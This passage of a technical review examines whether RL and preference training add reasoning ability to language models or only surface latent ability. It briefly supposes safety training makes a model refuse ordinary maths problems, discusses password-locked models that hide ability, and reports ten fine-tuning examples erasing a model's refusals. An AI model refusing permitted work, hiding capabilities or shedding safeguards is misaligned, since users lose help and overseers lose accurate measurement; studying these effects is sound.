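The models that Yue and colleagues tested may not have trained for long enough. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, found new patterns of reasoning after RLVR. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier runs had covered only one field, such as mathematics, and had ended before real exploration could begin. They also acknowledged some loss on pass@k, so *ProRL* doesn't fully contradict the crossing curves.

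Training for more steps probably won't raise pass@256 on its own. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell steadily between steps 150 and 450. But that run used only 2,000 problems from one field, and a longer run on varied tasks might go differently.

### When new problems come within reach

With ordinary models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what pretraining covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RLVR to problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right.

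On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, the result depended on the training data. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations in 128 attempts. RLVR on these problems raised pass@128 both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems that pretraining already covered, or on ones far beyond the model's ability, brought no comparable gain.

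Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found no such gains on standard mathematics tests, which pretraining data cover heavily.

The model still needed some earlier exposure. In another experiment, the team varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in an unfamiliar context, such as a school instead of a zoo. RLVR carried the model's skills over to the new context, even for long problems, when these simple problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. The models were very small and the tasks artificial, so the exact thresholds probably won't hold elsewhere.

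*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests that the gains on longer problems could come from ordinary improvement in each step. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the rate for the whole problem becomes 0.7⁵ = 17%, about 70 times higher.

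To test this, the researchers invented four kinds of algebra that could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by RLVR on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models learned to solve problems they could not solve before. Their success rates on whole problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, since training maximises the average reward and can lower performance on one type of problem while raising it on another.

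Whether this counts as new ability depends on the number of attempts. The paper treats a success rate of 0.24% as practically impossible and says to expect no successes in 128 attempts, but a model with that rate has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. With 1,024 attempts, the same training would count as only making an existing solution more frequent.

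The result also differs from that of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose model could solve the separate parts of a chain but did not learn through RLVR to connect them. In the algebra experiment, the problem includes an instruction to apply one operation after another, which may make the steps easier to connect.

A third approach helps the model with problems it never solves, where RLVR alone has no right answer to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled up to 256 answers to each problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They chose 10 that it rarely solved and 10 that it had not solved, briefly trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to these with SFT, and then applied RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times, measuring the model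 again each time.

Training with the teacher's solutions raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the model also learned from the teacher's solutions. It is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation can extend the range of problems a model solves, and it suggests that a few dozen well-chosen examples may be enough to start that extension.

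### What carries over to preference data

Apart from *LIMA* and the replies to it, these results come from RLVR, sometimes after SFT. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward represents and much less in how the algorithms work. If so, reinforcement learning with a reward model has the same limit as RLVR, which can reinforce only what the model samples.

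Wen and colleagues' argument changes with a reward model, though, because a and b become the approval that correct and faulty reasoning receive. A judge who can't follow the mathematics may approve a confident wrong solution more often than a hesitant right one. If so, b is greater than a, and training makes correct reasoning rarer.

DPO can go beyond what a model already samples when other models write the answers. A chosen solution from a 32B model may contain a method that a 7B student would almost never produce, as can a teacher's solution in SFT. The crossing curves therefore don't imply that DPO on such pairs leaves ability unchanged. It may still not add any, because DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answers along with that of the rejected ones. The OLMo team's AIME result is encouraging, but it uses at most 32 samples, which is at the lower end of the range where Yue and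 colleagues' curves crossed.

The advice to train at the edge of a model's ability applies most directly to preference pairs made from the model's own answers. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, eight samples will include a right answer to pair with a wrong one only 34% of the time, while 64 samples will do so 96% of the time. A developer who samples only a few answers will drop many of the problems from which the model could learn most. The edge also moves as the model improves, so a fixed set of pairs becomes outdated. Cai and colleagues measured the edge again in every round.

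A developer can apply the test to preference training by sampling 256 answers per problem from the SFT checkpoint and from the same model after DPO. Suppose the SFT checkpoint solves 400 of 500 problems at least once and the DPO model solves 410. The DPO model might have gained 25 problems and lost 15, which the developer would see by comparing the lists of solved problems as well as the totals. Fresh samples on the 25 gained problems would then help to show which gains were due to chance. If the DPO model solves one of these problems in half its new attempts, and the SFT checkpoint fails in another 1,000, DPO has very probably made the problem solvable at that sampling budget. If the DPO model solved the problem once in the original 256 attempts and never in the new ones, the first success was probably chance.

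## Testing whether format, prompting or steering explains a gain

Sampling hundreds of answers can show that a model was already able to solve a problem, but it doesn't identify which behavior training changed. The table lists four other tests that can help identify it, from least to most resource-intensive.

| Test | Result that supports a behavioural explanation | Result that counts against it |
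|---|---|---|
| Grade the same answers strictly and leniently | The gain almost disappears under lenient grading | The gain is just as large under lenient grading, which rules out format but not other habits |
| Give the starting model a better prompt, or the first words of its answer | It reaches the trained model's score | It stays well short with several sensible prompts |
| Steer the starting model | It reaches the trained model's score | Steering changes the format, but no more answers are right |
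| Train a control copy on rewards unrelated to correctness | The control gains about as much | Only the copy with correct rewards improves |

The results in the last column are weaker evidence, because a better prompt or steering direction might still exist. The experiments below all used RLVR, but a developer can run the same tests before and after DPO, with random preference labels instead of random rewards.

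### Grading the same answers twice

A strict grader accepts a right answer only in the required format, while a lenient one accepts it anywhere in the text. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) present a method called Fixed-SAE Track in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. They used both graders on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model they trained with RLVR for 600 steps. The model earned a reward only if its number was right and was inside an answer tag or a box.

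Training raised strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.175, but lenient accuracy only from 0.275 to 0.308. Judging from the confidence intervals, the test had about 120 problems, so the trained model solved about 15 more under strict grading and 4 more under lenient grading. In one example, the starting model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the tag. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tag.

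The habit also carried over to other problems. After RLVR on GSM8K word problems, strict accuracy on the harder MATH-500 rose by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3.

Longer training had a larger effect. The short run had levelled off because its learning rate was shrinking towards zero. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model. The tag or box now appeared in 98% of answers. Format alone can't explain the lenient gain, but the gain is only 13 more right answers on 120 problems. Some of those may be luck, since the starting model scored 0.275 in one evaluation and 0.300 in another.

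A gain under the lenient grader may also come from a habit such as checking work, and lenient graders make mistakes. This one looked for a boxed answer, then a tagged answer, then the last number in the text. If a model correctly answers 39 and then starts on another word problem, the grader may extract a number from the second problem instead. Training the model to stop after its answer would then look like better reasoning. Reading a sample of the answers on which the two graders disagree takes little effort and can catch this.

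### Better prompts and borrowed openings

If a few solved examples in the prompt bring the starting model up to the trained model's score, training was probably not needed to create the ability. Du and colleagues tried this with one of their starting models.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no examples | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Starting model, with examples | 74.8 | 45.2 |
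| Trained model, no examples | 76.0 | 61.4 |
| Trained model, with examples | 73.2 | 45.0 |

On GSM8K, the examples recovered 97% of the gain from training, but on MATH-500 they recovered only 36%. They may have been bad examples for MATH-500, because they also lowered the trained model's score there to 45.0, about the same as the starting model's. A better prompt might close more of the gap, so the 36% may not count against a behavioural explanation.

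A poor prompt for the starting model can make any training look good. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In several, the trained model scored below the starting model's official or standardised result. Some of the official results used prompts with solved examples and the papers did not, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a method that claims to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training. The Qwen2.5-Math models are especially sensitive to the prompt, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that differences in prompt format can shift their starting scores substantially.

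The tester can also write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code when it solves mathematics problems, although it cannot run the code and has to make up the output. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) forced several models to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The table shows the models' MATH-500 scores.

| Model | Usual opening | Python opening |
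|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 7.8 |

A single opening sentence raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B about half as much as RLVR with correct rewards, which raised it by 29.1 points. The same sentence lowered the scores of the models that are bad at this kind of reasoning. Adding an opening sentence therefore tests one habit in one model, and a failure to raise the score is little evidence about other habits.

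Making a model begin its answer with a particular word can also raise its accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that trained small models on artificial word problems) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by RLVR. The trained version began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". On 120 AIME problems, training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Forcing it to begin with "Alright, I" raised it only to 11.6%, but the difference between the two openings may not mean much, because the base model's own score varied by about 2 points between runs.

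### Steering the starting model

To find a direction for steering, Du and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning across checkpoints. They then looked for features that became more active during training. These mostly responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical markup, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem became less active.

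The researchers added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations near its last layer, at four strengths.

| Version | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a tag or box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
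| Steered, strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After RLVR | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At strength 10, steering matched the short training run on all three measures. Random directions did not produce the same peak, so the effect depends on the direction. This is good evidence that the short run mainly taught the model to present its answers differently. The match is approximate, since 0.192 and 0.175 correspond to 23 and 21 problems. Picking the best of four strengths also favours steering a little. The paper's abstract states that steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain, but the paper doesn't derive this figure, and its strict scores would give more than 100%.

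In an earlier analysis, Du and colleagues concluded that steering did not work, but they had steered too strongly and graded the steered answers only leniently. Steering improved the answers' format, which lenient grading does not measure.

They also looked for problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could solve only after training. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model solved and the starting model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token. But the starting model solved all 29 at least once in 64 random samples, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were right. Evidently, it could often solve these problems already. With a sample this small, though, the starting model might still be unable to solve up to about 10% of such problems in 64 attempts. Harder tests might contain many more.

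Steering did little for arithmetic itself. The researchers identified a set of features that the trained model seemed to need for calculation. Removing them lowered its lenient GSM8K accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of format features made almost no difference. Strengthening the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only 0.06 of a gain of about 0.34. These features stayed active while the trained model wrote but faded in the starting model, and adding a constant direction may be too crude to reproduce that pattern. The removal experiments gave clear results for the 1.5B model but were inconclusive for the 3B and 7B models.

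### Rewards that ignore the right answer

The test that takes the most compute repeats the training with a reward unrelated to correctness. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured the gains on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the starting model | 27.1 |
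| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The main change in the model's habits was that it used Python more often. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of these were right, compared with 28.0% of answers in words alone. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% instead of 28.0%, which doesn't fit the overall score.) With random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which accounts for 10 of the 21.4 points gained. Something else must explain the rest. Perhaps the model wrote code on problems where it helped most, or repeated itself less often.

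Shao and colleagues tested the role of code by withholding the reward from any answer that contained Python. Rewarding boxed answers then brought no gain, as expected. But the model still improved on MATH-500 when they rewarded wrong answers without Python, so code reasoning is not the only habit involved. With ordinary rewards for correct answers, the model used more code at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. This suggests that rewarding correct answers also taught it something that the other rewards did not.

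Llama and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. These models may have had no useful habit for random or wrong rewards to strengthen. Shao and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test training methods on several model families, since large gains on Qwen may not reflect better capability.

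It's surprising that random rewards favour any habit, because GRPO compares rewards within a group, so random ones push equally in both directions on average. Shao and colleagues suspect the cause is clipping, a rule that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can't rise above 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 without reaching its limit. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones. Without it, the team's runs improved or declined by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the cause unsettled, because other researchers find the effect of clipping too small to explain the result.

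Memorization is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%, so Qwen has very probably seen many of these problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly generated calculations, and Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards. Similarly, in the original study, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

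But memory can't explain every such gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B with random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. One checkpoint, which started at 13.5%, gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs on its own answers, and its best run reached 57%. Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. There was no mathematics to learn from in either case, so the training must have strengthened something that the instruction already brought out.

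The best runs are a poor guide to what random rewards usually do. Choosing the best of 16 or 32 runs by test score also uses information about right answers, which the random reward was meant to exclude. As with other control runs, it is fairer to compare averages over several seeds.

Making only some of the labels wrong can serve as a more gradual control. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common mistakes. Qwen's results on mathematics held up with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama's declined at 50%.

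If a model improves only when the rewards are correct, the labels mattered, but the gain may still be behavioural. Correct rewards, unlike random ones, can provide information about which of the model's existing methods succeeds more often, as in the earlier experiments on solution formats.

### How few words have to change

Another group of studies measures how many of a model's choices training changes. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-32B gave to the next token before and after RLVR. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions with one training recipe, and at more than 83% with another. Where they changed, training mostly shifted probability between tokens that were already likely under the base model. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions, so these results may not apply to every kind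 of training.

The researchers then let the base model write and replaced its token with the trained model's only where the two models disagreed strongly. With the first recipe, replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to the trained model's 25%. Conversely, putting fewer than 30 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to about 8%.

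Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with Qwen3-4B. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, which was 90.5% of the trained model's gain. The effect on the answers isn't limited to those 4% of tokens, because each replacement also affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

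Most of the replacements in successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2.6% were words such as "Alright" and "Wait" or the prefix "Re". The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered accuracy to 4.5%, which suggests that pausing to reconsider helps only at the right moment.

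In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du tried to get the gain without further training. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. In the formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning, this corresponds to a reward of ln p₀(y) with β = 1/3, which in effect rewards the model for answers it was already likely to give. Because there are too many possible answers to list, the method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the more probable versions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Karan and Du reported scores close to GRPO's on MATH-500.

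That would be strong evidence for a behavioural explanation, because every part of the method comes from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues got less favourable results when they retested it. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the scores of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, which is 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain, and more answers ended without a result. They allowed 8,192 tokens per answer, and the method might do better with other settings. For now, favouring likely answers seems to explain some of the gain on easier problems and little of it on hard ones.

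### Why recovering a gain does not prove that nothing was learned

The token-replacement experiments run the trained model at every step and use it to choose both where to intervene and what to write. This limits what we can conclude from them. Suppose a grandmaster replaces one or two of a weak chess player's moves in each game, and the player now wins like a grandmaster. He was able to play all the other moves, but he didn't know which ones to change.

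This help is harder to see with steering, because the trained model is no longer present when the starting model answers. But Du and colleagues found their directions by comparing the two models, so they still relied on training to identify what to strengthen. Their result shows that the starting model can use these directions, but not that it would have found them without training.

A small change to a model's weights can still contain what the model learned. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) reduced the change that reinforcement learning made to each weight matrix to its strongest rank-1 part, and rescaled it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two lists of 4,096 numbers can describe this part, while the full matrix has about 17 million entries. Adding only these parts to the starting model recovered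 about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average. The parts come from training, and the starting model does not have them. The same simplification did not work for SFT.

Two ways of answering with nearly the same average score on a single attempt can still differ in which problems they solve. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the mixed answers solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be chance, but the lead over the trained model probably isn't.

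If steering counts as part of the budget, any ability it brings out in the starting model was latent, and training surfaced it. Training has still taught the model when to use that ability, which may be most of what a user notices. A developer could get stronger evidence that the ability was latent by finding the steering direction without the trained model, for instance by comparing the starting model's activations on its own right and wrong answers. The developer could then use that direction to steer the starting model on new problems that it had failed in hundreds of samples. If it solved many of them, the ability was probably there before training, even though repeated sampling had not revealed it.

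## When reasoning scores fall: suppressed or lost ability

Preference training can also lower a model's reasoning score. The model may have lost an ability, or it may still have the ability but not show it because of a habit. GPT-4's low score on the faux pas test apparently came from its reluctance to commit to an answer.

### The alignment tax of InstructGPT

The best-known early drops in scores were in InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 by SFT and RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) calls these drops an alignment tax, meaning that the model gets worse at some tasks as it gets better at doing what users want. The choice of prompts probably contributed, since about 57% of them asked for open-ended writing or ideas, while classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for.

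The table gives scores for the largest models, with solved examples in the prompt. DROP requires comparing or counting things in a paragraph, SQuADv2 requires finding facts in a passage, and HellaSwag requires predicting how a short scene continues.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
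| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows OpenAI's remedy. During reinforcement learning, the team also trained the model to predict passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. The quantity to maximise became

average reward − β × KL divergence + γ × average of ln p(x)

where x is a pretraining passage, β was 0.02 and γ was 27.8. The team used eight passages for every answer the model wrote during training, about two million in all. The contractors who judged the answers liked them about as much as before.

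With the 1.3B model, the team raised β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 100 times its usual value. This sharply reduced the reward but still did not restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the RLHF prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts don't use.

The remedy prevented most of the loss, but that doesn't show whether the model trained without it had lost any ability. Part of the fall on DROP may come from the way the model phrased its answers, because the test measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", the answer "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" gets only about half the points. On DROP, the RLHF model was 14.5 points behind GPT-3 without examples in the prompt, but only 7.5 points behind with four examples,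 which show the short form. On SQuADv2, examples narrowed the gap only from 20.6 to 17.8 points, so most of that fall needs another explanation.

OpenAI suggested that its training mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That is a reason to think the training could teach the model little, but such a short stage could still damage abilities it already had.

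### Later stages that weaken reasoning

Reasoning models can lose some of their gains from RLVR when developers apply RLHF afterwards. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), NAVER Cloud's technical report on a Korean and English reasoning model, describes a "slight degradation" in reasoning after RLHF but gives no benchmark or figure for the loss.

Two features of the RLHF stage may have contributed. The reward model scored only the final response, so nothing directly rewarded good reasoning before it. The stage also had a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the SFT checkpoint, which had not yet gone through RLVR. If the team used the same penalty when it ran the stages in sequence, the penalty would have pulled the model back towards its state before RLVR. To fix the problem, the team mixed RLVR and RLHF prompts in every batch. It reports that this preserved the gains from both, but again gives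 no figures.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how far reasoning scores fall after safety training. They used SFT to train s1.1-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen-32B-Instruct, for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. They tried two versions of the data. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning before each refusal is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it answers. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully.

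| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but all three reasoning scores fell below those of Qwen-32B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. The model may have learned to cut its reasoning short on every question, or to refuse ordinary problems. In either case, the ability would be suppressed rather than lost. Scores fell much less with SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning, which fits the first explanation. Huang and colleagues don't report how long the model's reasoning was on the mathematics problems or how often it refused them, so neither explanation can be checked from their results.

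They conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning when one kind of training follows the other. Their results with other models are less uniform. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a DeepSeek model by only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the data. With a third model, LIMO32B, it lowered the score by 8.1 points without making the model safer (the harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5). The experiment lacks a control trained on short answers to harmless questions, which would show how much of the loss comes from the safety content.

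*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the starting model, and tries to avoid it by using verifiable rewards for the safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study that compared several remedies for the loss after RLHF and found that merging models worked best. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. The same paper cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off, so short examples may not always do as much harm as DirectRefusal did.

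### The recovery test

One way to tell whether an ability was suppressed or lost is to retrain the model briefly on a few examples of the task, and to train a similar model that never had the ability on the same examples. If the first model's score recovers much faster than the second model's score rises, most of the ability was probably still there.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems before preference training and 45% afterwards. The developer retrains it on 100 solved problems that don't appear in the test, and it reaches 59%. A control model retrained on the same examples reaches only 20%.

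| Model | Before the 100 examples | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose score fell | 45% | 59% |
| Control without the ability | 5% | 20% |

After retraining on a hundred examples, the model regained 14 of the 15 points it had lost. That is evidently too few examples to teach the whole ability, so preference training must have mostly suppressed it.

If the control had reached 55%, the test wouldn't show whether the first model's ability had been suppressed or lost. The examples would be enough to teach most of the ability from scratch, so the first model could have lost it and learned it again. The developer could repeat the test with ten examples, or with one, until the control learns little.

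A control that starts at 5% is not ideal, because the first model still solves 45% of the problems, which may make the rest easier to learn. A better control would also start at 45% but never have solved the other problems. With an openly documented model, an earlier checkpoint might work. If that control also rose to 59%, the test would give no reason to think the first model had kept a hidden ability.

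The developer should also retrain the original model on the same examples. If its score rises from 60% to 74%, the examples help any model, perhaps by teaching the answer format. The other model is then still 15 points behind. With 500 test problems, two separately measured scores near 50% can differ by about 6 points by chance.

The test would use very few examples on Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal model. About 1,000 solutions were enough to teach Qwen-32B-Instruct to reason at length, producing s1.1, so retraining the DirectRefusal model on all of them would probably succeed even if safety training had erased the skill. Qwen-32B-Instruct would be a natural control. If 20 solutions brought the DirectRefusal model's MATH-500 score back to around 90% but left Qwen-32B-Instruct near 65%, we could conclude that most of the skill had survived.

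### Hidden abilities that came back

Testing whether brief retraining can recover a hidden ability requires a model known to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used SFT to make such models. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They could then measure the hidden ability by using the password, and they tried to restore that performance without it.

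Recovery took little data. On tasks with long answers, such as mathematics and programming, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter contains little information. Training on one recognisable group of problems also restored performance on the others, and retraining could bring out abilities locked with a different password.

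The quality of the examples limited how much performance the locked models recovered. Models trained on examples from the weaker Llama 7B outperformed it but stayed below their own performance with the password, however many examples they got. Models that had to explain errors in code also fell short of their full performance when trained on good reference explanations, probably because they couldn't imitate those well. They came very close to it when the examples came from the strong model that had supplied the locked answers. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance, provided the examples weren't too poor.

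A failed recovery is therefore weak evidence that an ability is gone. The successful recoveries don't carry over directly to RLHF, because half of the locking data paired the password with strong answers, so training kept the ability in use while hiding it. Preference data that lower a reasoning score usually contain nothing that keeps the ability in use.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) studied falls that nobody had designed to be reversible. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused all the harmful requests in the AdvBench test. After SFT on ten examples that gave it a new identity, repeated ten times, it refused none. The paper considers it implausible that ten examples could erase what some 100,000 safety examples had taught. To restore the refusals, it used training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model. The paper calls a fall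 "spurious forgetting" when brief training on a few old examples undoes it. However, refusal is a behaviour rather than a reasoning ability, and may be easier to switch off and on.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that forgetting can even partly reverse when training includes no old examples. Small models were trained on facts about two sets of invented people, A and B, and then only on facts about new people, with answers similar to those for B. Recall of the A facts collapsed, partly recovered as the models learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. A score measured during the collapse would have greatly exaggerated the permanent loss.

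One explanation comes from a simplified model of memory. The internal representations of all facts share a component, so training on similar new answers (B) pushes them all in the same direction. This makes the B answers more likely everywhere and hides the earlier answers (A). But the A facts keep their positions relative to each other, and even at the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among the A answers for most of them. Once the model has learned the B facts, the shared push makes them harder to tell apart, so training reverses it. Smaller changes to individual facts continue to build up and cause the lasting loss.

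Removing the shared push prevented the collapse in the models trained from scratch. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought back old facts. The choice of data also mattered, because forgetting was slow and steady, without a collapse, when the new answers resembled both A and B. Preference data in which every chosen answer is a refusal might similarly push a model in one direction and hide abilities without erasing them, but these experiments tested only recall of facts and included no preference training.

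### When answers become too alike

Training can also suppress unusual answers while leaving the common ones intact. If raters slightly prefer text that sounds familiar, the reward contains a term a × ln p₀(y), where a is the strength of the preference. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the ideal result of training, as in power sampling, raises each answer's starting probability to a power:

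q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + a/β)

With a = 0.4, an answer that is twice as likely as another wins 57% of their comparisons. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 5. A model that used three methods for a problem 50%, 30% and 20% of the time now uses them 92%, 7% and 1% of the time. If only the third method works, the model's chance of success falls from 20% to 1% in one attempt and from 89% to 9% in ten attempts, although it can carry out the method as well as before.

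A developer could test for this by asking the model to list several methods, give a probability for each, and try them all. A list that repeats the most familiar method would be unusual, so the preference for familiar text should do less harm. If the third method reappears and works, training had suppressed it. The stated probabilities may not match how often the model uses each method, and a method missing from the list may still appear if the developer draws enough samples.

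A simple measurement of narrowing comes from InstructGPT, for which OpenAI compared the probabilities that its models gave to two versions of a sentence, one with "he" and one with "she". The average uncertainty, where 1 bit means an even split, was 0.74 bits for GPT-3, 0.50 after SFT, 0.62 after RLHF, and 0.74 again when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into RLHF. If every pair had the same split, it would be 79 to 21 for GPT-3 and 89 to 11 after SFT. These figures don't isolate the effect of preferences, because the SFT model had trained on the examples for 16 rounds, while the model that RLHF started from had trained on them for only two.

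Narrowing can also limit later training. The HyperCLOVA team found that the model explored less during the next stage if that stage started from an SFT checkpoint from a later round. Restoring variety may not restore every lost answer. Yue and colleagues made their trained model's answers as varied as its base model's, but it still solved fewer problems.

### Does SFT overwrite more than reinforcement learning?

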